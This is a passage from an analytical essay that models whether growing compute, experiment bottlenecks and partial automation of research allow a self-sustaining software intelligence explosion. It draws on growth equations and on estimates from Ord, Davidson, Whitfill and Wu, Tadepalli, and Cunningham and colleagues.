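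Exponential compute growth can turn exponential software growth into superexponential growth, but only when r is exactly 1. Even then, the acceleration isn't self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. If chips stopped growing after three years in the table's r = 1 case, software would keep improving at a rate of 17.2 a year, but that rate would stop rising.

This kind of growth does not reach infinity in finite time. Its first four software doublings take 6.0, 4.1, 3.1 and 2.5 months. Later doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of doublings so far, much as in the superexponential sequence in the opening comparison of growth types.

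Ord classifies this kind of growth separately. He starts from the general rule dA/dt = f(A), where the speed of improvement can be any function of the current level A. Growth is superexponential if f(A)/A increases without bound, so that A eventually overtakes every exponential. For A to reach infinity on a finite date, the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity must also be finite, because that integral is the total time A takes to pass through all the higher levels.

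If f is a power of A, as in the standard equation with chips held fixed, the conditions for superexponential and hyperbolic growth coincide, which is why many models treat the two as the same thing. But Ord finds rules that give superexponential growth without hyperbolic growth. Under dA/dt = A · log A, for example, A grows doubly exponentially (its logarithm grows exponentially) but never reaches infinity.

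| Rule for dA/dt | Growth of A | Infinite on a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | linear | no |
| √A | quadratic | no |
| A | exponential | no |
| A · log A | doubly exponential | no |
| A · (log A)² | faster than any hyperbola at first, less concentrated at the end | yes |
| A² | hyperbolic | yes |

The r = 1 case with growing chips is the A · log A rule with a constant added. Solving for software gives

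g_A = g_0 + λ · g_K · ln(A/A_0)

where g_0 and A_0 are the starting growth rate and level. Each doubling of software takes place on a larger chip stock than the last, and the size of that stock enters as the logarithm of the software level.

Ord thinks the zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth is narrow when growth is continuous, and that any extra difficulty in finding ideas could easily push a system out of it. He sees one plausible way in. Each AI researcher's productivity might rise in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. The factors A and log A would then have separate causes. Growth in physical compute provides another way in, but this route still requires r = 1.

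When r is at or below 1, exponential growth in compute therefore raises software growth by one class. In the r = 0.5 example, software grows quadratically with a fixed stock of chips and exponentially with a growing one. At r = 1, growth goes from exponential to doubly exponential. Above 1, software already reaches infinity in finite time with a fixed stock, so there is no higher class.

### Strong feedback: r above 1

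When r is above 1, software accelerates on its own, and new chips only bring the end date forward. Call the end date on frozen chips T_frozen, which equals 1/[(λ − β) · g_0]. With chips growing at g_K, the date becomes

T = ln(1 + λ · g_K · T_frozen) / (λ · g_K)

In the worked example, with λ = 1.2, β = 1 and a starting rate of 1.1 a year, growth in the chip stock shortens the time until software growth becomes infinite from about 4.5 years to 1.6. In the final stretch, software grows so much faster than the chip stock that the chip stock is nearly constant, and the curve has the same hyperbolic shape as it would with a fixed chip stock.

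Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r at 1.2 gives 5.5 years with a fixed stock of chips and 2.0 years with a growing one, so the conclusion doesn't depend on λ being above 1.

The size of the shift depends on how much physical compute grows during the time the loop would have taken without that growth. The next table uses λ = 1 and compares a slow start, at 1.1 a year, with a start at 22 a year after a large jump from automation.

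| r | Slow start, frozen chips | Slow start, growing chips | Fast start, frozen chips | Fast start, growing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 92 years | 4.9 years | 4.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.07 | 13.9 years | 2.9 years | 8.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.2 | 5.5 years | 2.0 years | 3.3 months | 2.9 months |
| 2 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 months | 1.0 months |

Compute growth matters most for a weak feedback loop that starts slowly. At r = 1.01, it shortens an acceleration that would otherwise take most of a century to less than five years. A strong loop that follows a big jump from automation would finish before the laboratory could install many new chips. Ord's assumption of constant compute is therefore a good approximation in the second case but a bad one in the first.

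The r = 1.01 case suggests that compute growth can matter to an explosion even when the software loop sustains itself without it. With compute frozen, the loop formally explodes, but in practice, over 92 years, researchers would run out of possible improvements, change their methods or give up, and nobody would see an explosion. Compute growth doesn't create the self-sustaining loop, but it could make the explosion fast enough to happen in practice.

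### What the infinities stand for

The three cases differ partly in whether software reaches infinity. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this, but he thinks a hyperbolic curve could still accurately describe many factors of ten of improvement before it broke down.

He lists several places where it might break down. There may be a limit to intelligence itself, or to how much intelligence a given amount of energy and matter can support. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each impose a lower limit. Flaws in the AI systems that began the climb could also stall it earlier.

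Whether AI progress looks infinite can depend on the measure. If an AI system stops making mistakes, the average time it works before making one becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100%. Similarly, unlimited effective compute might not help an AI system with problems that have no clear test of success, because much recent training depends on answers that a computer can check.

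Ord's strongest reason for doubting a finite end date is still the length of each improvement loop. Rewriting the tools around a model can take seconds, improving how laboratories train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. The very short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects each to run out of improvements unless the slower loops also progress.

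If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, he thinks a plausible path has several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It speeds up as AI takes over and shortens the rounds, then settles into faster exponential growth at a rate set by the minimum round length, and finally levels off near a limit. Growth is superexponential only while the rounds are getting shorter.

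Rounds of fixed length remove the end dates from the growth equation but leave the threshold at r = 1. With r below 1 and a growing chip stock, software settles at the same exponential rate as before. With r = 1 and a growing chip stock, each round multiplies software by a larger factor than the last, and the logarithm of that factor eventually rises by a constant amount per round. Software then grows roughly like e^(c·t²) for a constant c, which is faster than exponential but slower than doubly exponential. Ord gives a similar curve for monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. With r above 1, software grows doubly exponentially whether or not the chip stock is growing, and chips affect only the pace.

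A finite end date is therefore a poor way to tell r = 1 from r above 1 in practice. The two cases differ in whether the acceleration continues after physical compute stops growing.

### How much of each claim survives

Assuming fixed compute is conservative about speed, because new chips raise software's growth rate at every value of r and also add directly to effective compute. They bring the end date forward by anywhere from a few days, if the feedback loop is strong and follows a large jump, to decades, if it is weak and starts slowly.

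More chips don't make the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself. That depends on whether r exceeds 1, and r is a ratio of two exponents in the growth equation, λ and β, which doesn't include physical compute, K. An analyst who thinks there is a 60% chance that r exceeds 1 should still think so after learning that chips grow 2.5-fold a year.

The arithmetical argument is right on that point, but its reasoning is incomplete because it ignores the effect of chips on software's growth rate. When r is below 1, a growing supply of chips can make software accelerate for years before its growth rate levels off. In the r = 0.8 column, for example, the growth rate triples in four years. When r is exactly 1, the growing supply of chips keeps software accelerating indefinitely.

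How much the r = 1 case matters depends on how close r is to 1. It is very unlikely to be exactly 1, but the best estimates are not far from it. Tadepalli estimates a returns ratio for each of the two conditions in his model. The smaller ratio has a median of 0.99, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 2.21, and he sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07. With a fixed stock of chips, growth would look nearly steady for a long time at either value. With a growing stock, it would appear to accelerate dramatically at either value, but the acceleration would continue after chip growth stopped only if the value were 1.07.

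Compute growth can make an explosion more likely if we define an explosion by its effects, as Chan and colleagues do with the compression of years of progress into months. Suppose an explosion means that software progress reaches ten times its pace when AI took over research. If compute stays constant, that requires r above 1. If software progress starts at a rate of 1.1 a year and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the long-run ceiling on the pace of software progress is high enough to meet the tenfold threshold at any r above about 0.92.

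Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r is uniform on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives a 58% probability that r is above 1 and a 62% probability that it is above 0.92. Their r already allows for experiments, so using it in this simpler equation is only rough. The gain of four percentage points is small, and in some of the added cases the tenfold pace would take years to reach. At r = 0.95, it comes after about three and a half years of uninterrupted chip growth.

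All these figures depend on the assumption that doubling the number of chips doubles research effort, just as doubling software efficiency would. That is a strong assumption, because an AI researcher also needs chips to test ideas.

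## Whether more chips can replace better software

At any one moment, ten times as many chips and ten times the software efficiency seem interchangeable, because either lets a laboratory run ten times as many AI researchers. The same assumption is built into the growth equation, where research effort equals A × K.

Efficiency gains come from software research and feed back into it, using up ideas along the way. New chips don't use up ideas, but they arrive on a schedule that software research doesn't affect, even with ten million AI researchers.

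A chip can either run an AI researcher or test an idea. Software that halves the compute needed to run AI researchers frees chips for other work, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for tests. If tests limit the pace of research, having ten times as many chips speeds it up more than running the researchers ten times as efficiently.

### Researchers and experiments

Laboratories use a lot of chips for testing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and to other training that never fed into a public model. They report similar ratios at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

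Whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, σ. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips. A laboratory that wants the same research for the least money will then raise its ratio of chips to researchers by σ percent. At σ = 0 it needs the two in a fixed ratio, so it changes nothing. At σ = 1 the ratio rises by 1%, which leaves the split of the budget unchanged. Above 1, the ratio rises by more than 1%, so chips take a larger share of the budget.

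The usual formula with a constant σ is

F = [γ · C^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is research effort, C is compute for experiments, L is cognitive labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes C^γ · L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas form, which Forethought's simulation used with equal weights.

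The next table gives research effort when labour grows and experimental compute stays fixed, again with equal weights.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten times as many chips, split between AI researchers and experiments in the same proportions as before, would multiply effort by ten in every row. In the bottom row, no improvement in the efficiency of AI researchers could raise effort as much as one extra chip would.

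### Conditions for an explosion

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu put this formula into the growth equation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and hold everything except software fixed. In the notation used so far, an explosion then requires:

| Substitution | Condition with chips frozen | Software growth if the condition fails and chips grow at g_K |
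|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 | settles at r · g_K / (1−r) |
| σ = 1 | (1−γ) · r > 1 | settles at r · g_K / [1 − (1−γ) · r] |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | settles at r · g_K |

The last column isn't in their paper. It follows from their equations if experiments and AI researchers each keep a constant share of a growing chip stock.

When σ is above 1, AI labour eventually accounts for nearly all research effort, and the results for R = A × K still apply. At σ = 1, more labour always increases effort, but each doubling multiplies it by only 2^(1−γ), so r has to exceed a higher threshold.

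Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put γ at about two thirds, because they guess that laboratories spend between 59% and 75% of their research money on compute. This divides the returns to software research by three, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the three areas of AI research fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, well short of what an explosion would need if the chip supply were fixed. A growing chip supply still has a large effect, because it adds experiments as well as researchers. At r = 1.5 and γ = 2/3, with chips growing 2.5-fold a year, software growth settles at a rate of about 2.7 a year, which is nearly 16-fold growth annually.

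When σ is below 1, labour eventually becomes so plentiful that extra researchers add almost nothing, and effort approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) · C. With C fixed, the growth rate of software becomes a constant divided by A^β. For any positive β, this rate falls toward zero because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort has stopped rising. Only a negative β, where each discovery makes the next one easier, would sustain the explosion. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

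Now let chips grow. The ceiling rises in proportion to C, so effort grows at g_K and

dg_A/dt = g_A · [λ · g_K − β · g_A]

The bracket reaches zero at g_A = λ · g_K / β, which is r · g_K. Experimental compute has the same role here as the steadily growing human staff in the freeze test, and it also grows independently of the loop. Growth in the number of chips turns a slowdown into steady exponential progress, but it can't produce an explosion. Even r = 3, which would give a rapid explosion if labour could replace experiments, gives software growth at a continuous rate of only 2.7 a year when chips grow 2.5-fold a year.

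### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory minimises its costs, then

ln(C/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is their wage and p is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, so the question is how far laboratories shifted toward it. By this measure σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

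Their alternative model replaces experimental compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. If T is the compute for training frontier models, that number is

E = x · C/T

The factor x accounts for what can be learned from smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of full scale carry over to the largest models, x is 1,000. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive as training runs grew, even though each operation became cheaper. With a control for training compute, the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would not help without more near-frontier experiments.

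Whitfill and Wu say that the two kinds of estimate stay on their respective sides of 1 when they change the sample or the data, but one check is an exception. When they calculate the price of compute differently, the first model gives a σ of 0.89, just on the complements side of 1. With equal weights, that value implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times current research effort. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is also compatible with a σ of 1 and no ceiling. Using only data from 2020 onwards, the same model gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to show which side of 1 σ is on.

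The second model has a more basic problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Controlling for training compute then removes all the variation in research compute, so the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with prices. It can't show how laboratories adjusted the number of experiments, because the assumption holds that number constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third ratio also conflicts with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could affect both.

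Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that the best test would give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour, and the cheapest would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Whitfill and Cunningham say in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments isn't overwhelming.

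### Whether experiments have to grow with models

The two estimates reflect a disagreement about how large an experiment must be to be informative. If laboratories can learn from small tests what will work in a large model, they mainly need raw compute, and better software can reduce the compute each test uses. If only large tests are informative, a useful experiment takes more compute with every new generation of models.

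Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can predict results at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but only small ones at low compute, so a small test would have undervalued it. But researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI systems might learn to do this better.

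Software improvements have very different effects in the two cases. Suppose they make experiments cheaper at the same rate as they make AI researchers cheaper. The inputs to F are then A·C and A·L₀, where L₀ is the labour that the chips could supply at the starting level of software. Doubling both inputs in this formula doubles the output, so A comes out as a common factor:

F(A·C, A·L₀) = A · F(C, L₀)

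If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher, neither input becomes scarce relative to the other. The original growth equation then applies again, and software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips whenever r is above 1, even if σ is close to zero. If the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly and the two inputs are complements, experiments limit the pace of software progress.

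When only near-frontier experiments count, A cancels out. A more efficient training method increases the useful computation in the laboratory's experiments and in the frontier model by the same factor, so E doesn't change. A growing chip stock may not help either. If training runs take a constant share of the chips, C and T grow together and E stays constant. With σ below 1 and plentiful AI labour, software growth would then fade even while the chip stock grew exponentially. It would settle at a steady positive rate only if C grew faster than T, or if x kept rising because researchers learned more from smaller tests.

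A laboratory could also stop making its largest models more capable for a while. Each efficiency gain would then reduce T, so the same chips could run more full-scale experiments. A would again contribute to the feedback loop, but the laboratory would have to delay training better models.

### Davidson's case against a hard bottleneck

Epoch's researchers argued that complementary inputs would stop a software explosion early, citing an estimate that σ is about 0.7 for capital and labour in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, reconstructs and answers the argument. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 would cap software progress at about six times its current pace. Davidson says estimates for other parts of the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives caps of about 2 to 100 times the current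 pace. In his main example, ρ is −0.2 (σ = 0.83), and unlimited superintelligent researchers working on today's chips would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

This ceiling limits the starting speed, and diminishing returns then slow it further. Suppose software was growing at a rate of 1.1 a year before automation and immediately jumps to 32 times that rate, with λ = 1 and β = 0.83, so that r is 1.2. The table shows the growth rate and then the level of software relative to the start.

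| Years after the jump | Frozen chips | Chips growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 (1×) | 35 (1×) |
| 1 | 1.2 (60×) | 1.8 (107×) |
| 2 | 0.6 (135×) | 1.3 (470×) |
| 3 | 0.4 (220×) | 1.2 (1,600×) |
| In the long run | 0 | 1.1 |

If the number of chips keeps growing, software progress eventually returns to its rate before automation. Software would be far more advanced by then, so society would still have to cope with a sudden jump in what AI could do.

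Davidson thinks economic estimates of ρ are a poor guide to AI research. Studies usually observe ratios of labour to capital that vary about twofold, whereas an explosion would change the ratio by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. One explanation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms need time to reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

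Another objection is that those studies count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of typical. The survey is tiny and relies on guesses, but it covers a kind of improvement that manufacturing data leave out.

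Davidson also argues that a ceiling of 10 or less is implausible, and that even 30 seems too low, because abundant researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early, design better ones and speed up every piece of code. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This argument relies heavily on intuition about what superhuman researchers could do, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

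AI's history is a problem for the simple formula. Compute for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by three or four. Even the smaller gap means a ten-thousandfold rise in compute per researcher. If σ is 0.71 and laboratories now split their research budgets equally between compute and labour, the formula implies that compute took about 98% of the budget in 2012. Its share should then have fallen as compute became plentiful, but laboratories have been spending a growing share of their money on chips.

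Defenders of the bottleneck can answer by counting only near-frontier experiments, those close in scale to the largest training runs, which have not become plentiful. They can say that laboratories had to buy far more compute just to keep the number of these experiments from falling, which would explain why spending on chips rose. Davidson replies that the number did fall over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. That is good evidence against a strict need for near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about a future with millions of AI researchers, because labour was scarce throughout that decade and more staff could still find better ways to use the available experiments.

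It is also unclear why the benefits of better researchers should run out at roughly the human level. A laboratory whose staff thought ten times slower than OpenAI's would presumably make much slower progress on the same chips. If chips were a hard bottleneck, speeding thought up tenfold would help far less than slowing it down tenfold would hurt. That is possible, since today's laboratories compete for both chips and talented staff and so can't be badly short of only one, but it would be a striking coincidence.

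Davidson's last argument is that a laboratory needs only one good way around the bottleneck. It might extrapolate from small tests, improve the tools around a finished model, or have models generate their own training data. Each route has its own ρ, and the laboratory can choose the one that depends least on compute. A sceptic could answer that each route has its own limit, and even the best one may stop producing gains early in the explosion.

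Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks probably won't matter much at first but could after several factors of ten of progress. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. The ceiling needed for that depends strongly on β. In the frozen-chip example above, where β = 0.83, the ceiling would have to be about 16,000 times the earlier pace, which requires a ρ of about −0.07 or higher. At β = 0.25, the median in Forethought's simulation, it would only have to be about 60 times the earlier pace, which allows a ρ as low as −0.17. So across about half of Davidson's preferred range for ρ, an increase that large and fast is possible at the lower β but not at the higher one.

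### Efficiency and capability

Extra chips can also fail to replace software because AI can't yet do some of the work. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore splits research into many tasks and separates two effects of better AI technology, A. Efficiency is the work one unit of compute does on a task AI can perform, and it grows as A^η. Capability is the share of tasks AI can perform, and the share left to humans shrinks as A^(−μ). The exponents η and μ are the efficiency and capability elasticities. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency.

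The tasks are complements. Call the elasticity of substitution between them τ, to keep it apart from σ, and assume it is below 1. With human staff and chips both fixed, an explosion then requires two conditions:

λη/β > 1 and λμ / [(1−τ)β] > 1

The left-hand condition is r > 1 applied to the efficiency of AI labour. The right-hand condition requires AI to take over human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold up everything else. The smaller ratio determines the pace in the long run, so a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

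Human tasks impose a limit that no quantity of chips can lift. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and L people do the rest, research output can't exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−τ))

At Tadepalli's baseline of τ = 0.61, a laboratory with unlimited compute could achieve at most 5.9 times what its staff could alone if AI can do half of all tasks. One whose chips supply ten times as much labour as its staff would reach 4.3 times. Multiplying its chips by ten would raise that to 5.5, and doing so again would raise it to 5.8. Automating 90% of the tasks would raise the limit to about 370 times.

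Tadepalli solves the model only for fixed chips, but his equations also show what happens when K grows exponentially. Suppose that the capability condition holds and the efficiency condition fails. Human tasks stop being the constraint, research output follows the supply of AI labour, K · A^η, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to K^λ · A^(λη−β). The push from chips balances the drag from harder ideas at

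g_A = λ · g_K / (β − λη)

At that rate, research output grows β/λ times as fast as technology, while the human limit rises μ/(1−τ) times as fast. The limit rises faster than output whenever the capability condition holds, so human tasks never hold back the growing supply of AI labour. The steady rate then lasts as long as the number of chips keeps growing. Efficiency improves at η times this rate, which is the same long-run ceiling as in the simpler equation with λη/β in place of r.

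If the capability condition fails, the limit on research output gives

g_A ≤ constant × L^λ · A^(λμ/(1−τ) − β)

K doesn't appear in this bound and the exponent on A is negative, so software growth falls to zero however quickly chips arrive, because a fixed staff has to do the remaining tasks. If the staff instead grew at a steady rate n and chips kept up, technology growth would settle at a rate of λn / [β − λμ/(1−τ)].

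| Conditions that hold | Frozen chips, fixed staff | Growing chips, fixed staff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | explosion | explosion, sooner |
| Capability only | growth fades | steady exponential growth |
| Efficiency only | growth fades | growth fades |
| Neither | growth fades | growth fades |

Growing chips change the kind of growth only in the second row, which covers 37% of Tadepalli's simulated cases.

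Compute in this model only runs AI researchers. Tadepalli lists compute for experiments among the biggest potential bottlenecks he leaves out. If experiments are an input that AI labour can't replace, and better software doesn't reduce the compute they need, then even if both of his conditions are met, research output could grow no faster in the long run than the compute available for experiments. The growth rate of technology would settle at λ · g_K / β.

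## Whether growing compute can start a loop that then sustains itself

The best argument for Eth and Davidson's remark starts from the fact that AI doesn't yet do all AI research. As Ord points out, the equation R = A × K counts only AI labour. In a laboratory where people still do most of the work, better software adds little to total research effort, so the feedback loop is weak. The loop strengthens as AI does more of the work, and buying chips is one way to make that happen. Growth in compute from outside the loop might therefore carry a laboratory past a threshold, after which the loop could run without more chips.

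### People and AI in one workforce

Let L be the number of human researchers, K the chips that run AI researchers, and

R = L + A × K

AI's share of research effort is s = AK / (L + AK). If software improves by 1%, AI labour rises by 1% and total effort by only s percent. The extra effort speeds up software progress by λs percent, while harder ideas slow it by β percent. With L and K frozen, software therefore accelerates only if λs exceeds β, which is the same as

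s × r > 1

At r = 1.2, s must exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83, which means AI must supply more than five times as much research effort as people do. In general, when r is above 1, that multiple must exceed 1/(r − 1). If r is 1 or less, s would have to exceed 1, which is impossible however many chips are added.

New chips raise s because they increase AK/L, the ratio of AI to human labour, which grows at the rate g_A + g_K when human labour is fixed. In the next table, AI starts with a tenth of research effort, λ is 1, and software initially grows at a rate of 1.1 a year.

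| r | Share s needed | AI labour needed, relative to human | Years to threshold, frozen chips | Years to threshold, chips growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | above 1 | – | never | never |
| 1 | above 1 | – | never | never |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 5 times | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 times | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | equal | 2.8 | 1.1 |

At r = 1.2 with chips held fixed, software growth slows for a decade, to about 0.25 a year, before speeding up. If chips keep growing, it slows to about 0.8 a year and is back above its starting rate when s reaches 0.83. By then, chips and software have each improved a little under sevenfold.

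Hiring slows the growth of AK/L. If the staff grows at a rate n, AK/L grows at only g_A + g_K − n. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's headcount grew about 2.3-fold a year, or n = 0.85, which cancels nearly all of the contribution from chips growing at 0.92. The new staff also speed up research, but they keep AI's share down.

Laboratories can also raise s much faster than by waiting for more chips. If Chan and colleagues' figures for lightly supervised AI work at Anthropic (1% in March 2026, 26% in August) measured s, AI labour would have grown about 35-fold relative to human labour in five months. Chips growing 2.5-fold a year would account for less than a 1.5-fold rise. Better models explain some of the rest, and moving existing chips to new work may explain more. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference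 (running models to write code) grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. A laboratory can only make that kind of move once, and after that AI labour depends on the size of the chip stock again.

The threshold is also higher if experiments are a separate input. If experiments have weight γ in the Cobb-Douglas form, the condition becomes s × (1 − γ) × r > 1. At γ = 0.5, r has to exceed 2 even if AI does all the labour.

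### Chips cannot outrun what AI is able to do

Adding AK to L assumes that AI can do whatever work the chips have capacity for. In Tadepalli's task model, research effort is exactly L + AK as long as α, the share of research tasks AI can perform, is at least s. If s rises above α, the tasks only humans can do become the bottleneck.

Extra chips then weaken the loop. In the earlier example, AI can do half of all tasks and τ is 0.61. When AI labour equals human labour, 1% more AI labour adds 0.5% to research effort. With ten times as much AI labour, another 1% adds 0.19%, and with a hundred times as much it adds 0.05%. For a given set of automated tasks, 1% more AI labour can never add more than α% to research effort. At r = 1.2, chips alone can therefore push a laboratory over the threshold only if AI can already do at least 83% of research tasks. In the economist Benjamin Jones's (2025) analysis,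 the gain from AI likewise depends on the share of tasks it performs and the strength of the bottlenecks, as well as on its productivity.

This seriously limits the argument from a mixed workforce, because it means the number of AI researchers alone isn't enough. Someone who thinks compute growth matters also has to explain how it lets AI do more kinds of work.

### Larger training runs

Growing compute also allows larger training runs, which usually produce more capable models that can do a wider range of research tasks.

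METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 this has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before, and he attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. At those rates, the share of research tasks AI can do would rise from 50% to 83% in about five months. Software progress alone would take about eleven months at its recent pace, and it would probably slow without new chips. These estimates are very uncertain. Nobody has a list of AI research tasks, so he infers the automated share from how long people took on 96 benchmark tasks, and his range for software's share of the growth is 31% to 71%.

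METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts the same idea into an equation. The automated share f follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute and approaches 100% without reaching it. Automating a share f of the work multiplies what a given staff can do by 1/(1 − f). A 1% improvement in software therefore raises research labour by v × f percent, where v measures how quickly capability gains turn into automation. If v is 1, this is the same as the mixed workforce, with f in place of s. If v is above 1, v × f can also exceed 1, and the loop can sustain itself even when the returns to research labour are somewhat below 1. Eth and Davidson would count that extra gain as software improvement, so their r would already include it. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, so its forecast date deserves less weight than its clear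 account of how training compute could matter.

Cunningham and colleagues give the most general version. They draw AI progress as a graph, in which each arrow runs from an input to whatever it helps produce. An arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T, jointly produce capability, C. Capability and human labour produce further improvements in A. (Their A is narrower than software efficiency as a whole. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability.)

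The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. With outside inputs fixed, progress in A accelerates when

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here ε(Y, X) is the elasticity of Y to X, and Ȧ is the speed at which A improves. The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is 1 − β in the standard growth equation. The second is the loop through capability. If capability acts by raising research effort R, the condition can be rearranged to

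r × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

In the mixed workforce, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by s percent, so the last two factors multiply to s and the condition is s × r > 1. In general, the product of those two factors is not a share and can exceed 1.

Training compute, T, does not appear in the condition for a self-sustaining loop. If the elasticities are constant, larger training runs make AI more capable and speed up research, but they do not change the strength of the loop. Growth in T can start a self-sustaining loop only if the elasticities change with capability. Cunningham and colleagues think one of them, ε(R, C), does. They say the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

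If the loop strengthens as capability grows, training compute accounts for more than half of that strengthening so far. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Capability in this model depends on the product of the two, so compute accounts for nearly 60% of its growth.

A trained model keeps its abilities when the chip supply stops growing. If T stopped growing the day after the threshold was crossed, the loop would be no weaker than before. Better algorithms would keep raising capability, unless new algorithms help only at ever larger scale.

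### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to quantify their condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. In a regression across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7), and they assume the same proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

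A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore adds 0.065 points. At r = 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point.

The estimate compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It treats AI's contribution to engineers' productivity as about zero at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the time of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself.

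Cunningham and colleagues present this as a rough calculation, and small changes to it can reverse the answer. Staff estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If productivity had only doubled, the return would be 4% per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise in the return. If all the gain had come in the last eight points, the current return would be 17% per point, which is over the threshold.

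The value of r is just as uncertain. Their review of the evidence includes an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Using tenfold instead of threefold raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

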